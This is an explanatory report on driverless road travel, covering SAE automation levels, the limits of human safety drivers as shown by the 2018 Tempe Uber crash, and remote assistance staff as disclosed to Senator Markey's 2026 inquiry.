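# Driverless journeys: handing travel over to autonomous vehicles and removing human oversight

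## What it means to hand over a whole journey

Driverless travel means moving people or goods by road in a vehicle that nobody on board drives or supervises. Hardware and software, together called an automated driving system (ADS), do all of the driving within stated conditions. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Aurora (2026), a Pittsburgh company that automates heavy trucks, says its first driverless freight runs took place in April 2025.

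When someone hands over a whole journey, a machine takes over the driving and the person who could have corrected it leaves the vehicle. Companies have run automated vehicles for years with an employee behind the wheel, ready to take control, so the first change doesn't require the second. Much of the disagreement about driverless travel is about removing that person. To judge that decision, one needs to know which decisions a human driver makes on a journey, which of them a machine now makes, and who can still step in.

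### One trip of 300 miles

A drive from San Antonio, Texas, to McKinney, a suburb north of Dallas, covers roughly 300 miles, most of them on Interstate 35, and takes about five hours in reasonable traffic. Before leaving, the driver decides whether to go at all, given a forecast of thunderstorms, where exactly to end up, and whether to go through the middle of Austin or around it on the toll road. On the way, the driver makes many small decisions about speed, lane and braking, few of which they would remember that evening. Somewhere near Waco, the driver decides whether to stop and rest. If a tyre bursts, the driver has to find a safe place to stop, warn the traffic behind and work out whom to call.

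Engineers count only part of a journey as driving. The usual reference is J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a starting point in trying to tidy up the field's vocabulary. Under J3016, the driving task consists of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and using lights or the horn to make the vehicle conspicuous. It excludes strategic decisions such as leaving the house, choosing a destination and choosing a route.

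In principle, then, a machine could do all of the driving and leave the traveller in charge of the journey, but actual services don't divide the roles so neatly. The table compares an ordinary car with driver assistance that keeps it in lane and at a distance from the car ahead, a robotaxi (a driverless car that the public hails through an app), and a driverless freight truck. "Operator" means the company that runs the driverless service.

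| Decision | Car with driver assistance | Robotaxi | Driverless truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether and when to go | Driver | Rider asks; operator can refuse | Carrier asks; operator can hold the truck back |
| Destination | Driver | Rider, inside the service area | Carrier, among sites on mapped routes |
| Route | Driver, often with a navigation app | ADS and operator | Operator, largely in advance |
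| Speed and lane | System holds them; driver sets and overrides | ADS, within the operator's rules | ADS, within the operator's rules |
| Braking | System, with the driver watching for what it misses | ADS | ADS |
| Rest | Driver | No driver to rest | No driver to rest |
| After a breakdown | Driver | ADS stops the car; operator's staff do the rest | ADS stops the truck; operator's staff do the rest |

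Driver assistance changes little in this list. Even if the car holds its lane all the way to Waco, the driver is still involved in every item.

A robotaxi passenger gives up the whole driving task and a fair number of related choices. In FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*, Harry Campbell, who founded a newsletter on the industry and was among the first to ride a Waymo on a Los Angeles freeway in late 2025, said the car stayed mostly in the right-hand lanes and never exceeded the posted 65 miles per hour. He would have liked to go faster, but Waymo had already decided for every passenger that the car would keep to the limit.

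For the truck, the rows on rest and breakdown matter more. US federal rules let a truck driver drive for eleven hours before a ten-hour break. A 300-mile run fits easily within that limit, but Aurora's 1,000-mile route between Fort Worth and Phoenix goes well past it, and Aurora claims that eliminating mandatory rest can nearly halve the transit time. Breakdowns are harder to hand over, because a human trucker has to place warning devices, usually reflective triangles, behind a stopped truck, and a driverless truck has nobody on board to do it. Although this isn't part of the driving task, handing it over took a federal decision. In October 2025 Aurora said that it had received an exemption from the US Department of Transportation, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025). VnExpress' *Aurora mở rộng tuyến xe tải tự hành đến Texas* (2025) explains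 that the exemption allows flashing lights on the cab instead of triangles for renewable three-month periods.

Neither robotaxi company in San Antonio yet offers the trip to McKinney. Waymo's service there stays inside the Loop 410 ring road and off the highways, while Tesla's extends to Loop 1604 in the north of the city, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Both companies also run driverless cars in Dallas, so our traveller could ride without a driver at either end but would need one for the long stretch in between. Aurora's Dallas–Laredo route serves that corridor, but only for freight.

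### Who drives, who watches and who provides the fallback

The gap in the middle of the trip comes from the way engineers build and classify these systems. J3016 sorts them into levels from 0 to 5 according to who drives, who watches the road, and who provides the fallback, which is the response needed when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for.

At Level 0, a human does all of the sustained driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both, but at both levels a human remains the driver and must watch the road throughout. From Level 3 upwards, the system counts as an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 ADS drives and monitors the road, so the human can look away but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 ADS also provides the fallback. If it cannot or should not continue, it must bring the vehicle to a stable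 stop, called a minimal risk condition, without help from anyone on board. This makes driverless operation possible, in which an ADS drives and nobody in the vehicle is expected to supervise or take over.

The level describes the system's design, so a Level 4 car being tested with a safety driver on board is still a Level 4 car. Removing the safety driver changes the oversight without changing the level.

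Level 4 automation is restricted to an operating domain (in J3016, the "operational design domain"), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times for which the designers built the ADS. A company can remove the human because it has narrowed the conditions the vehicle may meet. Aurora, for example, stated in February 2026 that bad weather of all kinds had constrained its driverless operations in Texas roughly 40 percent of the time in the previous year. It also said that new software now allowed it to operate in rain, fog and heavy wind.

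The operating domain also covers decisions that J3016 leaves outside the driving task, such as whether to set out for McKinney in a thunderstorm. The driver makes that decision in an ordinary car, but in a Level 4 vehicle the operator makes it and can get it wrong. Waymo recalled vehicles in May 2026 after floodwater washed one of them off a road in San Antonio, according to Texas Public Radio.

The service map in a company's app may not match its vehicles' operating domain. A company may avoid an airport because its ADS can't handle the driving there, because it has no permit, or because it would rather use its few cars where there are more riders, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

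A Level 5 ADS would not be restricted to an operating domain. It would drive wherever and whenever a competent human could, so it would take the 300 miles in any storm that a sensible driver would go through. Nobody sells such a system, and Shi and colleagues report that researchers and practitioners agree present systems cannot realistically handle every situation that a driver in the vehicle manages. A car without a steering wheel is not necessarily Level 5. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has neither wheel nor pedals, but Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) described a paid robotaxi network that in September 2026 ran in six cities and only between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. Tesla planned to start selling Cybercabs to private owners in December 2026. Owners who reach whatever limits Tesla sets for those cars will be unable to take over and drive on.

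### Where human oversight can sit

Human oversight is a person's ability to notice that a vehicle is going wrong and to change what it does in time. Someone who lacks the awareness, power or time to do this is not overseeing the vehicle, whatever their job title.

Passengers can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others. Campbell watched the speed carefully on his freeway ride. In Las Vegas, riders in cars run by the Hyundai-backed company Motional have a screen that shows the route and what the vehicle has detected, and lets them adjust the temperature or reach human support, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. A rider may well notice trouble, perhaps before anyone else, but has to get someone else to act on it. The driver of a Level 2 car can reach the wheel and the brake, but may not keep noticing trouble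 with so little to do. Both have little time to respond, since a car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers about 95 feet every second.

People can oversee a vehicle from the driver's seat or from a remote desk, but only someone in the seat can hope to correct a swerve. J3016 separates remote assistance, in which a distant person gives information or advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself, from remote driving, in which that person steers, brakes or accelerates. Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, said in Reuters' *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas* that the company's remote staff never drive the cars but can, for example, tell them to avoid a road.

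The institutions that approve and withdraw systems also provide oversight. They include the regulator that issues permits, the federal agency that polices recalls, and the company safety staff who decide whether to release a software version. They act slowly and on whole fleets. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, six days after three of them entered a closed construction zone (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The order came too late to change anything in the construction zone, but it applied to every later trip, something no safety driver could do. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets and continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

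Remote staff and institutions still oversee a robotaxi after the human driver is removed. In the last second before a collision, however, none of them can act fast enough, so the car is close to free of human oversight. What happens then depends on the ADS and on the work people did beforehand.

### Driverless services in December 2026

Waymo runs by far the largest driverless service in the United States. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times in early December 2026 put its fleet at 4,000 vehicles in 15 cities. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulatory data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Tesla has grown quickly from a much smaller base. It had 42 automated vehicles registered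 in Texas in May 2026, according to Texas Public Radio. On 17 November it had 1,507, against Waymo's 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), which cautioned that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. Tesla also claimed one million unsupervised miles in September 2026, but TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* pointed out that Tesla had not said whether the total included testing. Tesla's driverless rides are confined to Texas and Florida, and its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carried a safety monitor in September.

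In freight, the counts are older and come from the company. Aurora had five driverless trucks regularly delivering goods in October 2025, according to Land Line, and planned to stop using an observer, requested by a partner, in 2026. In February 2026 Aurora announced a network of ten routes but listed five pairs of cities, so it presumably counts each direction separately. In July it announced the arrival of second-generation trucks and a new customer for Dallas–Laredo and Fort Worth–Phoenix. Outside the United States, China's Baidu has charged for driverless rides since 2022. The newest American entrant is Motional, which removed the safety drivers from its Las Vegas robotaxis on 2 December 2026, after nine months of offering rides through Uber with a person behind the wheel. Waymo and Amazon's Zoox were already carrying passengers in the city. Motional began with fewer than a dozen cars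 on the app and avoids the airport and highways, Reuters reported, and Uber's customers can still ask for a human driver. Major told Reuters that she didn't think anyone had yet built a Level 4 system that makes money.

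## The human supervisor in the driver's seat

Motional, before its Las Vegas launch, and Waymo, after its freeway ban, evidently thought it was worth paying someone to sit behind the wheel while they didn't fully trust the machine. But there is a serious argument that this person does much less than people would like to believe.

One argument for removing the supervisor is that people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. As engineers improve the machine, it fails less often, so the person has less practice and less reason to stay alert, and the remaining failures are the ones the engineers couldn't fix. A supervisor may therefore prevent few crashes while everyone, from the engineers to the passengers, believes there is a safety net. If so, a company loses little by removing the supervisor.

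There is good evidence for most of this. The conclusion, though, needs more than proof that supervisors do badly.

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

The problem is older than automated cars. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in industrial plants and on flight decks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave those operators to do the tasks the designers couldn't automate. This leaves the operator with the hard parts of the job, which are noticing that the machine has gone wrong and taking over.

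Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens, citing laboratory studies of vigilance that Mackworth published in 1950. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the process, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean.

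Taking over is no easier, because skills fade without use and an operator who has only been watching lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and emergencies are when the controls need unusual handling. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

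Safety drivers' attention won't necessarily lapse after half an hour, because they have traffic and pedestrians to look at rather than an unchanging dial. But the machine rarely makes errors, and later research suggests that this rarity is a major reason people miss them. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a death in Tempe, Arizona, reviews studies of "automation complacency", the drop in performance that occurs when people monitor an automated system less closely than they should. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants, and people detect failures less well in systems that seldom fail.

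Ordinary motorists show the same pattern with Level 2 systems. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. In their 2018 literature review, *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, Banks, Shaw and Large note that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey, although Tesla told drivers to keep them there. The NTSB counted inattention and overreliance among the causes of that crash and of another in Culver City, California, in January 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to find better ways to detect whether drivers were engaged and to alert those who weren't.

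Driver monitoring can detect a driver who has looked away. It has more trouble detecting one who is watching the road but thinking about something else, for much the same reason that Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without noticing the numbers. The cars in these two crashes date from the 2010s, so the crashes are weak evidence of how well drivers supervise the systems on sale in 2026 or how much newer monitoring helps.

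### Taking over at 65 miles per hour

To take over from an ADS or a driver assistance system, a person has to notice that something is wrong, look at the right part of the road, understand what is happening there, and then steer or brake. An alarm helps the person notice the problem but does much less to help them understand it. Sparrow and Howard (2017) say in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that regaining a grasp of the situation can take anywhere from two seconds to more than thirty.

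The table shows how far a car travels at 65 miles per hour (about 29 metres a second) in each of the times that Banks and colleagues gathered from earlier studies.

| What the studies measured | Time | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest response to an emergency | 1.2 seconds | 35 metres |
| Warning that drivers needed to resume control safely, in one study | 7 seconds | 203 metres |
| Warning after which drivers did about as well as in manual driving, in another | 8 seconds | 232 metres |
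| Slowest response to an emergency | 15 seconds | 436 metres |
| Slowest response when nothing was urgent | 25.7 seconds | 747 metres |
| Time to steady the steering after taking over | 35 to 40 seconds | 1,020 to 1,160 metres |

These distances don't include braking. With the hard braking that police found possible at the Tempe crash site, a car at this speed would need roughly another 47 metres to stop, so even the driver who responded fastest would travel more than 80 metres in total.

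The spread in how long drivers need to take over matters more than the average. If a manufacturer times its warnings for the median driver, half of all drivers will have too little time. Having a hand on the wheel isn't enough either, because most errors come in the seconds just after a takeover.

The slow takeover times don't apply to every supervisor. A safety driver who is watching the road with hands hovering over the wheel has already done most of the looking and noticing. Slow takeovers also do little harm when the handover is planned, such as at the end of a freeway, because the car can announce it well ahead. They become a problem when something changes suddenly and the car gives late warning or none.

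### The crash in Tempe

In Tempe the warning came a fifth of a second before the car hit someone.

Uber was testing its own ADS there in modified Volvo XC90s. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and be ready to take over, the other to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

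The company had also removed protection from the car itself. A standard XC90 could warn its driver of a collision and brake automatically for a pedestrian, but Uber disabled these functions whenever its ADS was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes weren't able to prioritize between conflicting commands. When Uber's own software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The operator was supposed to step in during that second, but the car gave no alert that it had begun. If the software then calculated that its permitted braking couldn't prevent the crash, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

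Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. An Uber car was approaching at about 44 miles per hour with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
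| 5.6 | Radar detects her; software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between "other" and vehicle | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label returns to "other"; software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision; one-second wait begins | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
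| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her. Its sensors had tracked her for more than five seconds, but every time the software changed her label it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily into the car's lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for jaywalkers.

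Vasquez looked at the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but the tablet's data didn't support this. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her and that her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause of the crash.

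The board called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which seems right. Mackworth studied a different problem, since his subjects tried to keep watching and couldn't. Vasquez's show was streaming before she reached a public road, and her longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came about a quarter of an hour into the drive. She had completed the same route 73 times with the ADS driving. The Tempe crash is good evidence that people stop trying to watch a machine they have come to trust, but it shows little about how long they can keep watching if they try.

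Uber could have seen what its operators were doing, because every car had a camera pointing at the driver's seat. It seldom checked the recordings, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg's life or at least reduced the force of the impact. The car came out of a bend 243 feet from her, 3.9 seconds before the collision, and full braking at any point in the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. The Volvo's own automatic braking might also have prevented the collision. In a simulation by Volvo that assumed the sensors worked perfectly, it did so in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

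The belief that a supervisor adds safety can make a car more dangerous. Uber could accept a one-second wait, disabled emergency brakes and an ADS that didn't expect jaywalkers because somebody was always supposed to be ready to brake.

### Who absorbed the blame

Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that she might seek charges against the person in the driver's seat. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) treats the case as an example of an older pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it, and this protects the system's reputation.

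Madeleine Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society institute, developed the idea from older accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water in a crucial tank, and the operators relied on an indirect reading that was wrong. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, its autopilot disengaged, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. American headlines focused on the pilots, though Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish traces part of this blame to certification rules, which treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, so the pilot becomes the only part of the system that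 can fail.

Vasquez only partly fits the pattern. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, "It was not a question of if but when", NHPR reported. But she controlled where she looked, and if the NTSB is right that watching the road would probably have prevented the crash, she deserved some of the blame. She had no say over the brakes, the one-second wait or the empty passenger seat. The NTSB named Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

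Elish doesn't claim that every automated system makes a scapegoat of its human operator. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. She also focuses more on public perception than on law, and legal responsibility once the driver's seat is empty is a separate matter.

### A poor supervisor or none

Trained people can do better than this. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the ADS was driving, and the company's cars had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Some of those encounters presumably ended well because an operator braked, although accident reports don't record crashes that were avoided. Uber's records also include a collision in which an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had crossed into the car's lane, and hit a parked car instead, which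 was probably the better outcome. Even Sparrow and Howard, who think supervision is hopeless for ordinary motorists, accept that paid professionals can resist inattention to some extent.

How well a driver supervises the car depends heavily on working conditions. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and the cars went no faster than 25 miles per hour. Two hours is still four times as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could stay attentive to an uneventful display. But a second person can notice what the first one misses, and having a colleague in the car makes it harder for the driver to watch television.

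Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ADS makes a dangerous error once every 100,000 miles and that its supervisor catches only half of them. Removing even this bad supervisor would double the number of uncorrected errors. Now suppose that engineers make the ADS ten times better and that the supervisor, who has grown complacent, catches only one error in ten. Uncorrected errors now occur about once every 1.1 million miles with the supervisor and once every million without. Removing the supervisor adds far fewer uncorrected errors in the second case, mostly because the ADS has improved. The decision to remove the supervisor therefore depends on how often the ADS goes wrong on its own, as well as on how badly people supervise it.

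A supervisor could also do net harm, by taking over when the machine was right or by giving engineers an excuse to leave out other protection. The Tempe crash is a clear case of the excuse, since Uber's car had no effective way to brake without Vasquez. But if Uber had taken Vasquez out of the car and changed nothing else, Herzberg would still have died, because Vasquez turned the wheel only two hundredths of a second before the impact and braked after it.

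A private car with a Level 2 system still needs a human supervisor, because nothing else provides the fallback. Banks and colleagues conclude that the driver must stay involved at all times. Sparrow and Howard draw nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same research, arguing that the safest car to sell would be one that needs no attention from anyone inside. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns cars already on the road and the second concerns what manufacturers should build next. Both reject a car that does nearly all of the driving but relies on a person to take over without notice.

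Bainbridge had a stricter rule for failures that unfold within a few seconds. She wrote that they need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the system if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. On a freeway, this rule applies whether or not someone is in the driver's seat.

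## Remote staff who help driverless vehicles

Companies that take the person out of the driver's seat still employ people to help the vehicle from a desk, sometimes on another continent. Waymo and Zoox had described this work in public, but outsiders knew little about how many people did it or how much they could do. On 3 February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. May Mobility works with transit authorities and ride-hailing firms, and Nuro develops an ADS for other companies' vehicles. The replies are among the best sources on the subject, but they are the companies' own accounts, written to a critic who wanted to regulate them.

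### Watching, advising and driving from a desk

Remote staff can monitor a driverless vehicle, advise it or drive it. Monitoring means receiving data from the vehicle, such as camera images and its position, and judging whether anything is wrong, without changing what the vehicle does. Shi and colleagues treat monitoring as part of advising and driving, because people can monitor effectively only if they know what to look for.

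Remote assistance and remote driving both change what the vehicle does. Shi and colleagues distinguish them by where the remote person's input enters the vehicle's software, regardless of whether the person uses a steering wheel or a mouse. An ADS senses its surroundings, plans a path and a speed, and then operates the steering, throttle and brakes. If the person's input goes into the sensing or the planning, the ADS is still driving and the person is assisting it. If the input goes straight to the controls, the person is driving.

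Suppose a car stops for a dark patch on the road that might be a shadow. A remote worker with a wheel and pedals could steer straight over it on a screen. If the software uses this only as confirmation that the patch is harmless, and then drives on by itself, the worker has assisted the car rather than driven it.

Six of the seven companies told the senator that their staff do not drive the vehicles. Interiano (2026) went furthest in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writing that Aurora designed its trucks not to accept remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator, so that neither its staff nor an intruder could drive one.

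Waymo has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent could prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says nobody has ever used this outside training. Under the test that Shi and colleagues propose, whether this counts as assistance or driving depends on which part of the software handles the prompt, which outsiders can't see. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's program in 2025, and Waymo reports that the auditors found it consistent with the industry's best practice for remote assistance, which was written by an industry consortium. Aurora says it led that effort.

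Tesla is the exception. Its staff may take direct control of a vehicle moving at 2 mph or less and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla told the senator that this was a last resort, for moving a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to fetch it.

The low speed hasn't prevented crashes. In Austin in July 2025, a remote operator took over a Tesla robotaxi, increased its speed and drove it up a kerb into a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. A second crash under remote driving happened there in January 2026. Both cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers. In the third crash, in May, a Model Y that needed help to leave a dead-end road in Houston ended up on a grassy slope and hit a tree stump. Tesla coded this crash as remote operation but described the automated driving system only as "being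 supported remotely", according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

These three crashes can't be turned into a crash rate, because Tesla hasn't disclosed how often its remote staff drive. Markey had also asked each company about crashes in which remote staff played a part. Tesla left that question out of its letter of 26 March, although two of the three crashes had already happened.

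### One request for help

A driverless car can come up behind a lorry stopped in its lane with hazard lights flashing. The lorry may be about to move, or its driver may have left it there. In a letter dated 17 February, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, explains what happens in a situation like this.

According to Waymo, its ADS sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if the ADS could go ahead without it. Waymo's system then finds a free agent certified for that type of request. Requests range from simple checks, such as whether a rider has left the car dirty, to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

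The agent receives a question and images of the scene. Companies differ in what else they provide. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the ADS detects and can see its planned actions. Motional's staff see only the outside of the car and the ADS's proposed plan.

Meanwhile the ADS stays in control and keeps working on the problem. If the lorry pulls away, the car can follow it and nobody needs to answer the request. Waymo says the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies.

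If the lorry stays, the agent answers the question, approves the plan or suggests a path. At Motional, for example, an agent might advise the vehicle to make two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pickup area. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average at Waymo.

The ADS then checks the advice against what its sensors detect and either follows it, waits before following it or rejects it. In a video Waymo published in 2024, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the car has moved on, the agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

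The companies' safety argument depends heavily on that last check. All seven assured the senator that the ADS would not follow dangerous advice. If they're right, a tired or badly trained agent could leave a car stranded without being able to make it crash.

However, J3016 defines remote assistance as help for an ADS in a situation that it "cannot manage", and an ADS that can't manage a situation may judge advice about it poorly. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent who tells the ADS that an area is safe to drive through after the ADS has detected an object there. The ADS may then ignore the object, which weakens its ability to avoid a collision. They conclude that when advice takes a vehicle outside its operating domain, the agent must keep watching until the vehicle is back inside it.

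*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that reaches a construction site it can't handle, calls for help, and follows a remote operator's guidance through it. If the connection deteriorates halfway through, the operator can no longer help, and the automated driving system is in a place its designers didn't prepare it for.

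The companies haven't said how often, if ever, their advice takes vehicles outside their operating domain. May Mobility told the senator that its staff approve choices that may go beyond the vehicle's "pre-approved driving behavior". Those choices don't necessarily take the vehicle outside its domain, but they do allow staff to permit actions the ADS would not otherwise take.

### What the companies disclosed and what they withheld

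Senator Edward J. Markey published his findings on 31 March. No company would say how often its staff intervene, and this finding drew the most attention. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and that the public deserves to know how often it happens.

Aurora replied that the frequency of remote assistance sessions varies. May Mobility said that companies don't count these sessions in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and said a raw count isn't material because most requests are resolved without staff help.

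Waymo's objection to the raw count is reasonable, because the count would treat a check for litter the same as a suggested path around a fire engine. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions lead to human input that changes the vehicle's driving plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would largely have avoided the problem.

Motional came closest to an answer. It said that help with unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent. This shows that the mix of requests has changed, presumably because the ADS got better at driving around such obstacles, but not how many requests there are.

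Waymo is also the only one of the seven to use staff overseas. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed this at a Senate hearing on 4 February, and Waymo later said in its letter that about half of its agents were in the Philippines. Agents there must hold a Philippine driving licence, have a clean driving record and speak English at an upper-intermediate level. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules and keeps the most complex work, such as responding to collisions, for a team in the United States.

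Markey's office considers a US licence a basic requirement for anyone who influences a vehicle on American roads. A licence certifies that someone can handle a car and knows the traffic rules. Remote staff who never drive the car have little need for driving skill, but they do need to know the rules to answer questions such as whether it may pass a stopped school bus. A test on American traffic rules would check that knowledge more directly. Waymo's agents take certification tests for each kind of request, but outsiders can't judge how well these cover the rules.

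Working hours got less attention than licences, but they may matter as much. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, day or night. May Mobility's staff work shifts of just under seven hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waiting for requests is different from watching a road, so the research on safety drivers doesn't apply directly, but staff probably perform worse in the twelfth hour of a shift than in the first.

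The companies also gave very different figures for latency, the time a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the person. The table shows the one-way delays they reported to the senator, in milliseconds (thousandths of a second).

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 (median) | None published |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 (median) | None published |
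| Nuro | 200 | None published |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to agent, 80 back | None published |
| Zoox | None published | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | None published | None published |

The absence of a figure matters most for Tesla, whose remote staff can drive its vehicles. Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, though its earlier letter, in February, said only that such a delay can reduce driving performance. The office also acknowledges that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

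Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, to investigate. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced that he was preparing legislation on where remote staff may work, their qualifications, permitted delays and reporting.

### Forty-three vehicles and seven metres

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles, but the ratio is easy to misread. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* described the 70 as "overseeing" the fleet, which makes it sound as if each agent watched 43 cars.

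Waymo says nobody watches any of its vehicles continuously. Remote agents answer requests from the whole fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which are not all on the road at once. Some of the 70 agents belong to the team that deals with collisions and towing.

The ratio is also a poor measure of how much help the cars need. Waymo's fleet was driving about four million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 miles an hour. If an answer took an agent 30 seconds, which is only a guess, 70 agents could give 8,400 answers an hour, or about one for every three miles of driving. But if the cars needed advice only once every three thousand miles, the same 70 agents would spend most of their shifts waiting.

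The figure shows that Waymo could not switch to continuous human monitoring without hiring many more people. It also shows that the system relies on requests being spread out over time, but many may arrive at once in a power cut.

A message typically takes 250 milliseconds to reach Waymo's staff abroad. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers about 7 metres in that time, so an agent in the Philippines watching it on a freeway sees it about 7 metres behind its actual position. For staff in the United States, the distance would be a little over 4 metres.

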